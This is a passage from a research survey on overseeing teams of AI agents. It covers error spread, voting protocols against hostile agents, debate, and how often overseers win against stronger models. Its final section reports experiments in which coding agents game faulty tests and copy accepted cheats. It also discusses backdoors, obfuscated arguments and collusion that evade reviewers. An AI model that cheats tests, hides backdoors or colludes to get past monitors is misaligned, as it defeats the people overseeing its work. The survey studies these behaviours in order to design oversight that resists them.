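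The best design depended heavily on the task. On financial research, which divides naturally into separate questions, success rose from 34.9 percent with one agent to 63.1 percent with a coordinator and 60.9 percent with peers. On a planning game where each step depends on the last, success fell from 56.8 percent with one agent to 28.2 percent with a coordinator and 33.2 percent with peers. On software repair, the benchmark closest to the example of 100 coding agents, one agent solved 52.2 percent of problems, the coordinated team 50.6 percent and the peers 49.4 percent. But each of the software repair scores comes from only 20 problems per model, so the differences could easily be chance.

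Kim and colleagues held the amount of reasoning fixed and tested whether a team uses it better than one agent does. A company that adds a reviewer usually pays for the review on top of the work, so it could see a benefit that this comparison would hide. The growth in turns is still a warning. A curve that Kim and colleagues fitted to their data predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, against 7 for one. The curve is based mostly on very small groups and combines all the designs, so it is weak evidence about a system in which each agent reviews two changes and doesn't debate them.

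### How much a hub's detection rate matters

A simple calculation shows why a check before the final result can contain errors. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, derives it as part of a wider comparison between agent systems and gene regulation. Suppose that *n* agents each produce one part of a result, each part is wrong with probability *p*, and a single wrong part spoils the whole. If their errors are independent, the whole fails with probability

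1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>,

which is never more than *np*. One agent alone fails with probability *p*, so working as a group multiplies the risk by at most *n*.

Now a hub reads every part and catches each wrong one with probability *d*. A part stays wrong only if its author makes an error and the hub misses it, so *p*(1 − *d*) replaces *p*. The risk grows by at most *n*(1 − *d*).

In the company with 100 coding agents, suppose each change has a 2 percent chance of breaking a rule. Without a check, at least one violation enters the codebase on 87 percent of days. With a supervisor that catches 90 percent of violations, this happens on 18 percent of days. The amplification is 43 without a check and 9 with the supervisor, below the bounds of 100 and 10.

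The derivation does not require a hub to do the detecting. Two peer reviewers with veto power who each independently catch 70 percent of violations together catch 91 percent. The bound therefore supports checking work before merging it, whether a hub or peers do the checking. It also assumes that the hub never fails, adds no errors and catches every kind of violation equally often. If the hub cannot detect a particular backdoor, *d* is zero for that backdoor and the hub gives no protection against it.

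Banu warns against putting Kim and colleagues' figures into this formula, because they measure a different quantity from the one it uses. The ratio of 17.2 to 4.4 would imply a detection rate of about 74 percent, but the independent teams had three agents, so their amplification as the bound defines it could not exceed 3, far below the reported 17.2.

### How one error spreads

The formula treats each agent's error as separate, but agents also copy errors from the messages they read. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, followed a single false claim through groups of agents. They gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. At each step they counted the agents whose output repeated the claim or relied on it, but not those that rejected it.

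They ran this in six popular frameworks for building agent groups, two for each of three network shapes:

- **Chain:** each agent passes its work to the next. The claim advanced one step at a time.
- **Star:** a hub exchanges messages with all the workers. The claim reached most of the group in one jump, as soon as the hub accepted it.
- **Mesh:** agents broadcast to one another. The claim reached nearly everyone within three steps.

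In five of the six frameworks, every agent had accepted the claim by the end. Some of those groups included a reviewer or quality tester, so having an agent in that role did not reliably stop the claim from spreading.

Xie and colleagues describe the process with a model borrowed from epidemics. In each round, every neighbor that holds the claim passes it on with probability *β*. An agent with *m* such neighbors therefore accepts it with probability

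1 − (1 − *β*)<sup>*m*</sup>.

For the mesh, the fitted value of *β* was 0.37, so in each round an agent with one misled neighbor accepts the claim 37 percent of the time, and an agent with ten misled neighbors accepts it 99 percent of the time. Repetition by many peers looks like confirmation even when they all got the claim from the same source.

Agents can also drop a claim, with probability *δ* per round. In the model, a new error grows at first if *βρ* exceeds *δ*, where *ρ* (the spectral radius) measures how strongly the connections in the network feed back into one another. In a mesh, where all *n* agents read one another, *ρ* is *n* − 1. In a star, where a hub has two-way links to every other agent, *ρ* is the square root of *n* − 1. With 100 agents, *ρ* is 99 in the mesh and about 10 in the star. If agents had a 30 percent chance of dropping an error each round, it would grow in the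 mesh once *β* passed 0.3 percent, but in the star only once *β* passed 3 percent.

The agents in the experiments were far from either threshold. The fitted values of *δ* ranged from 0 to 2.5 percent, so agents almost never gave up a claim they had accepted. The shape of the network affected the speed and route of the error more than whether it took over. The threshold can also be misleading. In a strict one-way chain, an error can reach the last agent, which may write the final result, even though *ρ* is zero and the formula predicts no growth.

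In peer checking, then, the connections that let agents correct one another also let them mislead one another. This is another reason to hide votes until every reviewer has voted.

Xie and colleagues also built a monitor that sits between the agents. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. It passes claims that match the record and returns contradictory ones to the sender for correction. The company can choose how many new claims to verify. The researchers tested the monitor with planted false claims and measured the tokens used per usable, uncorrupted result.

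| Protection | Runs with an uncorrupted final result | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Agents recheck their own output | 32% | 12,749 |
| Monitor, new claims pass with a warning label | 89% | 21,227 |
| Monitor, verifies new claims from hub agents only | 93% | 30,844 |
| Monitor, verifies all new claims | 94% | 57,610 |

Verifying only the claims of hub agents gave almost the same protection as verifying everything, using a little over half the resources. The monitor had to be able to block messages. When Xie and colleagues let it detect false claims but not block them, only 3.1 percent of runs ended uncorrupted, barely more than the 2.2 percent without any protection. A supervisor that can only write reports would probably help just as little in a group where errors spread this fast. However, the monitor is itself a central part of the system, and nobody tested the system with a faulty monitor.

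### Voting protocols run on language models

Three other projects adapted the fault-tolerance methods of distributed computing. The table compares what each of them tested.

| Protocol | Faulty agents in the test | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-weighted voting (Zheng and colleagues) | 6 of 7, all of them weaker models | Simple agents that follow fixed rules | Correct group answer on all ten questions in the best version |
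| Filtering by the receiver (*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*) | 1 of 7 hostile, 2 more of them weak | Confidence-weighted voting | 80% against 43% on math problems |
| Leaderless scoring (Jo and Park) | Designed for less than half in each of two groups | Votes on one leader's answer | Better answers and faster agreement |

In Zheng and colleagues' protocol, each agent first adopts the answer of any more confident neighbor. The group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence, breaking ties by the number of supporters. The researchers measured confidence either by asking the agents for a number or by reading it from the models' internal activity.

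The "malicious" agents in this test were weaker models that did not lie, so the 85.7 percent share of faulty members does not contradict the one-third bound. They were GPT-3.5 models grouped with one GPT-4o-mini, or copies of an older Llama model grouped with one newer Llama. Each sent everyone the same honest attempt and an honest confidence score.

Many of the six "malicious" agents gave correct first answers. In the math runs with stated confidence, 59 to 70 percent of all first answers were correct. If the one stronger agent was always right, the "malicious" agents were right 52 to 65 percent of the time. So 30 to 41 percent of all first answers were wrong, far below the six-sevenths expected if every "malicious" agent had been wrong.

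In the version that reads internal activity, six of the seven agents began with the wrong answer, and in a fully connected group all seven ended with the right one. This result depends on a small program that Zheng and colleagues had trained to tell right answers from wrong ones by the model's internal activity. The program was correct 84 to 95 percent of the time on test data. A good enough test for correctness can find one right answer among a hundred proposals, so the number of bad proposals hardly matters. The one-third bound applies when the group has no such test and has to rely on what its members report.

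*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) tests the version with stated confidence against a single hostile agent. The group had four strong agents, two weak ones and the hostile agent, which gave wrong answers with a confidence of 100 percent. On 100 math problems, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 81 to 50 percent as they adopted the hostile agent's answers. On 30 commonsense questions, it fell from 85 to 17 percent. The protocol had seemed to survive six faulty agents, but here it failed with one in a group of seven, which is well within the classical limit.

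In that paper's remedy, each agent scores the answers it receives from its neighbors and ignores what the senders say about them. Of the answers that score below its own, it discards up to *F* of the worst, where *F* is the number of bad neighbors it expects, and then uses the rest to revise its answer. Every agent needs at least *F* + 1 neighbors so that at least one answer remains. With this filtering, the strong agents in the same fully connected group fell from 81 to 78 percent on the math problems, and the whole group answered 80 percent correctly.

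That result is a successful defense, but it is no better than what one strong agent achieves alone. The method also needs many more model calls. With *n* agents and *T* rounds, it takes *n*(1 + 2*T*) calls, so seven agents and three rounds would need 49. The extra calls are worthwhile if nobody knows in advance which agent is sound. The method's guarantee is also fairly weak because it covers only the scores that the receiving agent assigns. If the receiver makes the same mistake as the sender, it will give the wrong answer a high score and keep it.

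In Jo and Park's test of leaderless scoring, faulty writers inserted advertisements or changed numbers. Faulty evaluators colluded with them by giving full marks to bad answers and zero to good ones. The protocol combines the scores with a geometric median, which extends the ordinary median to several criteria at once.

A simplified example with one criterion shows why a median helps. Three honest evaluators give a good answer 60, 62 and 65 points and a bad answer 20, 22 and 25. Two colluding evaluators give the good answer 0 and the bad one 100. The bad answer wins on the average, 53.4 to 37.4, but the good answer wins on the median, 60 to 25. With a third colluding evaluator, the bad answer would win on the median too.

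Up to nine small open models wrote the answers, and most of the evaluators were much stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the arrangement resembles a panel of supervisors more than a group of equals. A company that wants strong supervision without relying on one supervisor could reasonably use it, but advertisements in the text are much easier to spot than a hidden backdoor.

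### When the faulty agent is at the center

A few of these experiments put the faulty agent at the center of the group, which is the closest they come to testing a supervisor as a single point of failure. Higher numbers are better in every row of the table.

| Experiment | What it measures | Fault at the center | Fault elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, LangGraph framework | Agents that did not accept the false claim | 0% | 90.3% |
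| Xie and colleagues, CrewAI framework | The same | 0% | 84.1% |
| Zheng and colleagues, math | Agents with the right final answer | 68.6% | 100% |
| Zheng and colleagues, safety questions | The same | 4.3% | 42.9% |
| Huang and colleagues, Camel system | Programs that work | 25.3% | 29.3% |
| Huang and colleagues, MetaGPT system | The same | 22.0% | 26.8% |

Xie and colleagues report the clearest result. When the false claim started with a worker, the hub mostly kept it from the other agents, but when it started with the hub, every agent accepted it. If these rates held in a group of ten where an error was equally likely to start with any agent, the error would reach an average of 19 percent of the agents in one framework and 24 percent in the other, far fewer than in a mesh. The star is therefore safer against accidental errors, but an attacker who could choose where to start would choose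 the hub.

The rows from Zheng and colleagues come from the version with stated confidence. They need careful reading because six of the seven agents were weak in both columns, and only the position of the one strong agent changed. It could reach all the others directly from the center, but its answers had to pass through a weak hub when it was at the edge. In Huang and colleagues' two systems, the agent in the "center" column gave the others their tasks. Errors in that agent did somewhat more damage than errors in the agent that wrote the code, though the gap is only four or five points.

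Kim and colleagues tested a coordinator that was weak but not hostile, on 100 web research questions. They replaced either the coordinator or all three workers with a cheaper model from the same company. Compared with a team that used only the stronger model, teams with a weak coordinator scored 13 points lower with OpenAI's models, 1 point lower with Anthropic's and 14 points lower with Google's. Teams with three weak workers scored 15, 6 and 19 points lower. With OpenAI's and Google's models, a weak coordinator therefore lowered the score nearly as much as three weak workers. Peer groups were less affected, and replacing one of three debaters with the cheaper model did not lower the score with any company's models.

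A faulty leader does less damage if the group can replace it, because the group mostly loses time, as long as the voters recognize bad proposals. If a third of the agents are faulty and the group picks leaders at random, it needs 1.5 attempts on average to get a working leader, and the first three leaders all fail about 4 percent of the time.

The centers in the other experiments also handed out tasks or information, which gave them a way to mislead the whole group. A supervisor that only approves or rejects finished work can't mislead the group that way. If it fails, it either blocks everything, which people will notice quickly, or approves everything, which they may not notice.

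No experiment here measured that second case, but the numbers from the hub calculation allow a rough estimate. The company's 100 agents produce two violations a day. A supervisor that catches 90 percent lets through 0.2 a day, and two peer reviewers who each catch 70 percent let through 0.18. The supervisor's average rises to 0.38 a day if it silently approves everything on one day in ten, and the peer reviewers' average rises to 0.27 if ten of the 100 always approve everything. The increase is smaller under peer review because a faulty reviewer usually has a working partner, while the supervisor has no backup when it fails. This advantage disappears if all the reviewers run on one model and the fault is in that model.

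## Experiments with debate and AI judges

A supervisor may approve a bad change because it is too weak to see the flaw. Debate, one of the hybrid designs, addresses this problem. Two strong models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge, a person or another model, decides between them.

### Why a lie should be easier to expose than to defend

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. Two copies of a model take turns making short statements, and a judge picks a winner, with one side's gain being the other's loss. The paper's central claim is that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, because a liar has to defend every part of a false answer, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw.

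One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims that there are 80,000 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. The judge can only add numbers and check whether a single number is prime. The debater must state how many primes lie in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 80,000, so at least one of them is false. The opponent points to a false count, the debater splits that half again, and after about 20 splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check.

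Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the debaters play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks one model's answer, with no second model arguing against it, can settle only problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify, which researchers believe is much smaller.

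"AI Safety via Debate" also describes a small experiment in which a judge identified handwritten digits from six pixels. The judge was right 59.4 percent of the time with random pixels. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name a digit in advance, the judge was right 88.9 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 74.4 percent when the liar could change its answer during the debate. For code review, this suggests making the author state what a change does before the critic replies.

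The prime-counting argument needs an honest debater who knows the true counts, and finding them may take an enormous amount of work. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the original theory assumed the honest side could simulate exponentially many steps. They designed protocols in which the honest side can win with a manageable number of steps, even against a liar who uses exponentially many.

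In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported a harder problem from tests of debate with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Suppose a debater argues that a large number has no factors by dividing the possible factors into 100 ranges and claiming that each contains none. Quick tests can show that the number does have factors, so both debaters know at least one claim is false. But to identify a false claim, the honest debater would have to find a factor, which is impractical if the number is large enough. Barnes and Christiano had no fix for these "obfuscated arguments".

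*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial remedy in theory. The second debater assigns a probability to each claim instead of having to pick out a false one. In the example, it could call each range 99 percent likely to be empty, which casts doubt on the whole argument without locating the error. A reviewer would face much the same difficulty if an agent spread a backdoor over many harmless-looking edits.

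### Early tests with hidden and visible information

In 2024, Khan, Hughes and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on questions about science fiction stories. The debaters had read the story and the judge had not. Each debater defended one of two answers over three rounds and could quote the story, and a program marked which quotes were genuine. For comparison, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked questions. (Researchers call this arrangement consultancy.)

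Language model judges answered 48 percent of questions correctly without help, 54 percent with the adviser and 76 percent with debate. Human judges got 60, 78 and 88 percent in the same conditions. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as advisers did. However, Khan and colleagues note that without verified quotes, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge couldn't detect it.

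Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the test to nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate again beat an adviser with an assigned answer on all of them. The comparison with a judge working alone was less favorable:

- **The debaters had a text that the judge could not see.** Debate helped every judge except the weakest. But judges did better still when they read the text themselves.
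- **Everyone had the same information.** Debate gave a small benefit or none. The weakest judge did worse with debate than alone, and so did a judge as strong as the debaters.

Debate can easily outperform a single adviser that must defend a wrong answer half the time, so Kenton and colleagues also tested advisers that defended the answer they would have chosen themselves, much as an agent explains code it wrote. Judges were then about as likely to believe the adviser when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against the adviser, judges noticed wrong answers much more often, though they also rejected somewhat more right ones.

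### What a critic adds with newer models

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for the conditions under which debate helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its solution. A copy of that model, acting as critic, could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. It also shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself when it reached a correct verdict.

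| Debater and judge | Change in score (points) | Judge did its own checking, without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

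Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

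Where debate helped, it was mostly because judges rejected more wrong solutions, which corresponds to fewer misses in oversight. The critic's opening statement accounted for the whole gain, and further rounds changed only 1 to 6 percent of verdicts. On code, replacing the critic with a second adviser did not close the gap. This suggests that one independent critique is worth paying for in a company, but a long exchange usually is not.

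Results for AI judges are mixed on factual questions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, which could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, about what guessing would give.

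Very weak judges may do better when the stronger models they oversee cooperate instead of debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step. This method beat debate by an average of 6.3 points with the weakest judge, but lost to it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger judges. Cooperation is also a risk for oversight, because the judge sees no objection if both models settle on the same false answer.

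These experiments used debate to reach individual verdicts, but Irving and colleagues proposed it as a way to train models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics, with a weaker, fixed Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the trained model learned to convince the judge of wrong solutions, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic that earned points when the judge rejected a solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with the critic, 72.6 percent without it, and 77.3 percent when the model was trained on the true answers.

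The critic could exploit the judge too, so a critic needs limits and tests of its own. In early runs, it won almost every case by writing longer and longer critiques, because the judge favored length. A 150-word limit stopped this but also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors. A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, found that debate training raised accuracy, but the critic also learned to win with spurious objections.

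### When the overseer is much weaker

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how success depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the evader's rating in a game is *d* points above the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10<sup>*d*/400</sup>).

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in eleven. Each model also has a general rating, based on people's votes between chatbot answers. Engels and colleagues fitted lines relating this general rating to skill at overseeing and at evading in four games. They used these lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the target model's general rating were 400 points above the first trusted overseer's.

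| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers discuss and vote to find one hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right one of two answers | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | A reviewer spots hidden behavior in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor keeps an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7 percent is almost no better than chance, and it is far higher than the other results only because a judge that guesses is right half the time. More encouragingly, stronger judges did better on most of the debate datasets, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. In the backdoor game, which is the closest to code review, extra ability helped the attacker more than the reviewer. Stronger attackers mainly wrote more backdoors that worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to detect than weaker attackers'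 were.

The estimates also cover intermediate overseers, where a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an evader of equal general ability, because overseeing is easier than evading, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to both skills. Against a target 400 points stronger, a single overseer succeeds half the time. With one intermediate model, each of the two steps succeeds 76 percent of the time, and both succeed 58 percent of the time. With three intermediate models, the chance that every step succeeds falls to 52 percent.

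If overseeing is no easier than evading, one step of oversight succeeds 9 percent of the time and two steps succeed 6 percent. Adding levels to a tree of supervisors can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether overseeing is easier than evading. The games used models from early 2025 that followed instructions to misbehave, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

### Discussion among peers

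Researchers also use "debate" for discussions without a judge or assigned sides. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes a version in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again over several rounds. A majority vote then decides the final answer. This is a peer check. To show that the discussion helps, a study has to compare it with a vote on the same number of independent answers.

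*Debate or Vote* (2025) made that comparison and found that voting alone accounts for most of the gains credited to discussion. On seven benchmarks, one small model averaged 72.1 percent alone and 76.9 percent when several copies voted without talking. A second model rose from 62.0 to 72.4 percent in the same way. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier research that discussion does not consistently beat a vote of the same size on tasks with known answers. If the models can check an argument, discussion may lead them to agree with the member who is right or with the one who sounds most confident.

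Carro and colleagues tested what happens when AI judges discuss a debate before giving a final verdict. They gave each judge a true or false belief about the general topic and formed panels in which one side had one more member than the other. The table shows how often judges in the minority changed their answer during the discussion.

| Panel | Correct minority gave up the right answer | Wrong minority adopted the right answer |
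|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges drawn from different models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges drawn from different models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Discussion among copies of one model changed right answers to wrong ones more readily than it corrected wrong ones. Mixed panels showed the opposite pattern, though the difference between the two kinds of panel was statistically clear only with seven judges. At that size, discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels from 58.3 to 64.3 percent, while the accuracy of identical panels fell from 50.9 to 48.1 percent, a drop that could be chance. The mixed judges also had different personas, which may explain part of the difference.

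Requiring judges to agree made the results worse. In panels of three copies, the share of minority judges who switched rose from 25 to 54 percent, and the panel's accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. Accuracy fell even in panels that started with a correct majority, from 92.6 to 81.9 percent. Talking after the debate did not improve the accuracy of human groups, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent.

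In code review, one of three reviewers might notice a backdoor, and the other two might talk it out of objecting. If reviewers behave like the three copies in this experiment, that would happen about a quarter of the time. Having each reviewer record any veto before the discussion, with no way for the others to remove it, prevents this. The reviewers can still talk afterward to help the author fix the problem.

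### Layered review in healthcare

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, tested a hybrid design with several levels of review. (The two other studies cited as Kim and colleagues are by different groups.) The design imitates a hospital, where a nurse may call a physician, who may call a specialist. One agent chooses the expertise that a case needs, and another assigns agents with that expertise to three tiers. Each reviewer states the risk level, its confidence, its reasons and whether a higher tier should look at the case.

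A case moves to the next tier if any agent in the current tier requests it or the tier agrees to it after discussion. The next tier can accept the case or send it back with comments. A separate agent then reads all the opinions and writes the final assessment. The table compares this design with simpler ones on four benchmarks. All the designs use Gemini 2.5 Pro, and higher scores mean safer results.

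| Design | Risky medical prompts | Health safety questions | Triage decisions | Misleading images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 48.5 | 90.8 | 53.2 | 84.7 |
| One agent playing all the roles | 57.9 | 87.0 | 55.1 | 89.2 |
| Majority vote | 54.4 | 85.2 | 54.1 | 78.6 |
| Peer discussion | 60.6 | 86.0 | 55.5 | 87.4 |
| Three tiers | 64.6 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 90.3 |

The tiers did best on all four, but some of the leads are small. On health safety questions, the best single-agent prompt scored 91.3, 0.7 points below the tiers. On risky prompts, the tiers' four-point lead over peer discussion is about the size of the variation Kim and colleagues report for their own system. The lead is clearest on triage, where the tiers scored 62.0 and the best alternatives scored 57.1.

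Kim and colleagues then removed agents tier by tier. Removing all three agents in the first tier lowered safety the most, and removing the single agent in the third tier lowered it the least. This comparison doesn't isolate the importance of each tier, because the tiers had different numbers of agents and few cases reached the third. But other tests also suggest that the first tier matters most. Putting the strongest models there and weaker ones in the higher tiers was nearly as safe as using the strongest model everywhere, while the reverse order was less safe.

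The escalation rule helps explain this, because a dangerous case that enters at the first tier reaches the specialists only if a reviewer there notices the danger. With three reviewers like those in the earlier blind-spot example, about 3 percent of these cases would never be escalated, however good the specialists are. The first tier is therefore the wrong place to save money by using a cheap model.

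The design also held up better than two other multi-agent systems when Kim and colleagues added agents told to play down risks and resist escalation. But the agent that writes the final assessment remains a single point of failure.

### From answers to courses of action

Most of these judges chose between two answers or decided whether one answer was correct, but an agent in a collective may take hundreds of actions before it submits anything, and a violation can be in the sequence of actions rather than the result. Irving and colleagues suggest holding one debate per action in such cases. If each of the company's 100 coding agents takes 300 actions a day, that would mean 30,000 debates a day. One critique and one verdict on each finished change would take 200 model calls, but might miss violations that appear only in the log of actions.

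A critic that reads this log for the judge could catch them. This resembles Khan and colleagues' experiment, in which the debaters had read a long text and the judge had not. Debate has helped most in that setting. The company would need a program that checks quotes against the original log, and the agents must not be able to edit that log. If the log is short enough for the judge to read, Kenton and colleagues' 2024 results suggest that the judge should read it directly.

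Violations are also much rarer in the company's work than wrong answers were in most of these tests. With two violations among 100 daily changes, a critic that must always object would argue against 98 proper changes a day. If it persuaded the judge in 5 percent of those cases, the judge would raise about five false alarms for every two violations. Elasky and colleagues' version fits this work better because the critic can agree with the author. The critic can also support an objection with an input that makes the program fail. Ordinary software can run the program on that input, so this check doesn't rely on the judge's opinion.

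In debate, the judge still makes the final decision, so its weaknesses remain, such as a preference for work like its own. Debate also depends on the critic opposing the author, which it would not do if the two colluded. A company could plant violations and measure whether the critic finds more of them than the judge does alone, and whether the judge checks the critic's evidence before accepting it.

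## Experiments on agents copying, reporting and colluding with each other

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers made an agent faulty by telling it to misbehave or by corrupting its messages. An ordinary agent that sees another agent break a rule can copy the violation, warn the group, tell a person or cover it up. Supervisors and peer checks both depend on how it responds, which several teams measured in 2026.

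### How one accepted cheat spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments covering 20,111 agent submissions. Each agent received a programming problem with visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions banned editing the tests or writing code that recognizes a test's input and returns the expected answer. An agent that could not finish the task within these rules was supposed to stop and explain why. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore, almost by definition, cheated.

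Agents that worked alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. A program labeled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 percent of the team agents cheated. The increase came mainly from one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. Of the lone agents that read this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that did not read it.

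Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. These agents worked in live teams, and part of the gap may be because some problems are easier to cheat on than others. In a more controlled experiment, Vaid gave agents prepared records that differed in the number of accepted cheats.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
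|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single example produced most of the effect. For gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments, the increase under controlled conditions was from 44 to 96 percent, which is large but smaller than the figures from the live teams suggest.

Whether agents copied a cheat depended on its label as well as its code. When Vaid showed agents the same cheat, nearly all of them copied it if it was marked as accepted in the record, and most still did if it was marked as rejected. Adding a one-line note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96 to 68 percent.

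Two things could explain this pattern. An accepted cheat suggests that the system tolerates the violation, and agents often gave this as their reason for copying. The cheat also contains code that passes a test honest code cannot pass, which would explain why agents copied even rejected cheats.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat later. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of them cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents that had not seen one. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39 against 32 percent). Restarting agents from a clean state, as Castro and Liskov do with their replicas, should therefore remove much of the effect if the cheat is no longer in the shared record.

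### A reviewer that rejects and peers that warn

Vaid tested a central check and a peer check in separate experiments. In the first, an AI reviewer read the submissions and assigned the labels. It ran on the same model as the workers but approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Each worker then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always with the reviewer's rejection next to it, and 59 of the 172 workers still cheated.

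The peer check ran in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. In networks where they posted warnings that the test was faulty, it was 12 percent by then. Cheating passed mainly between neighbors. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

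| | Central AI reviewer | Peer warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | One reviewer, which labeled submissions | 64 planted honest agents among 256 |
| Could it reject a cheat? | Yes, and it rejected 171 of 172 | No |
| Agents that cheated | 34% | 12%, against 30% without warnings |

The percentages in the last row come from different problems and different kinds of record, so they do not show that warnings work better than a reviewer. Many agents tried to cheat under the reviewer, but it would have stopped nearly all of them. If the 59 cheating workers had submitted their code to the same reviewer, it would have approved an average of about 0.3 of the 59 cheats. If it had missed 10 percent of violations, it would have approved about six. The warnings reduced the number of attempts, but nothing in the network stopped the roughly 90 agents that still cheated in the final round.

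A company could combine mutual checks with a single supervisor by having agents warn one another and a reviewer decide what enters the codebase. It could also keep rejected changes out of the agents' shared workspace, so that a cheat doesn't spread after the reviewer catches it. Vaid suggests testing this but did not do so.

Warnings worked much less well when the record labelled a cheat as accepted. After the same warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated when the record had no label, and 82 percent did when it had the label. Agents could learn the rule from the warning and how the system enforced it from the label, and most followed the label. The form of the warning also mattered. In a test without labels, a second warning in the chat reduced cheating from 12 of 80 agents to 2. But when an honest agent put a note above its own code in the record saying it had stopped work,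 78 of 84 agents still copied the accepted cheat, compared with 81 without the note.

In the 100-agent company, a reviewer who notices a disabled test should therefore report it before the change is merged. If the change has already been merged, the company should visibly reverse it. Vaid also recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which agents can't see and so can't target.

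Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested copied accepted cheats, as did two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This ranking may not hold elsewhere, because Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5.

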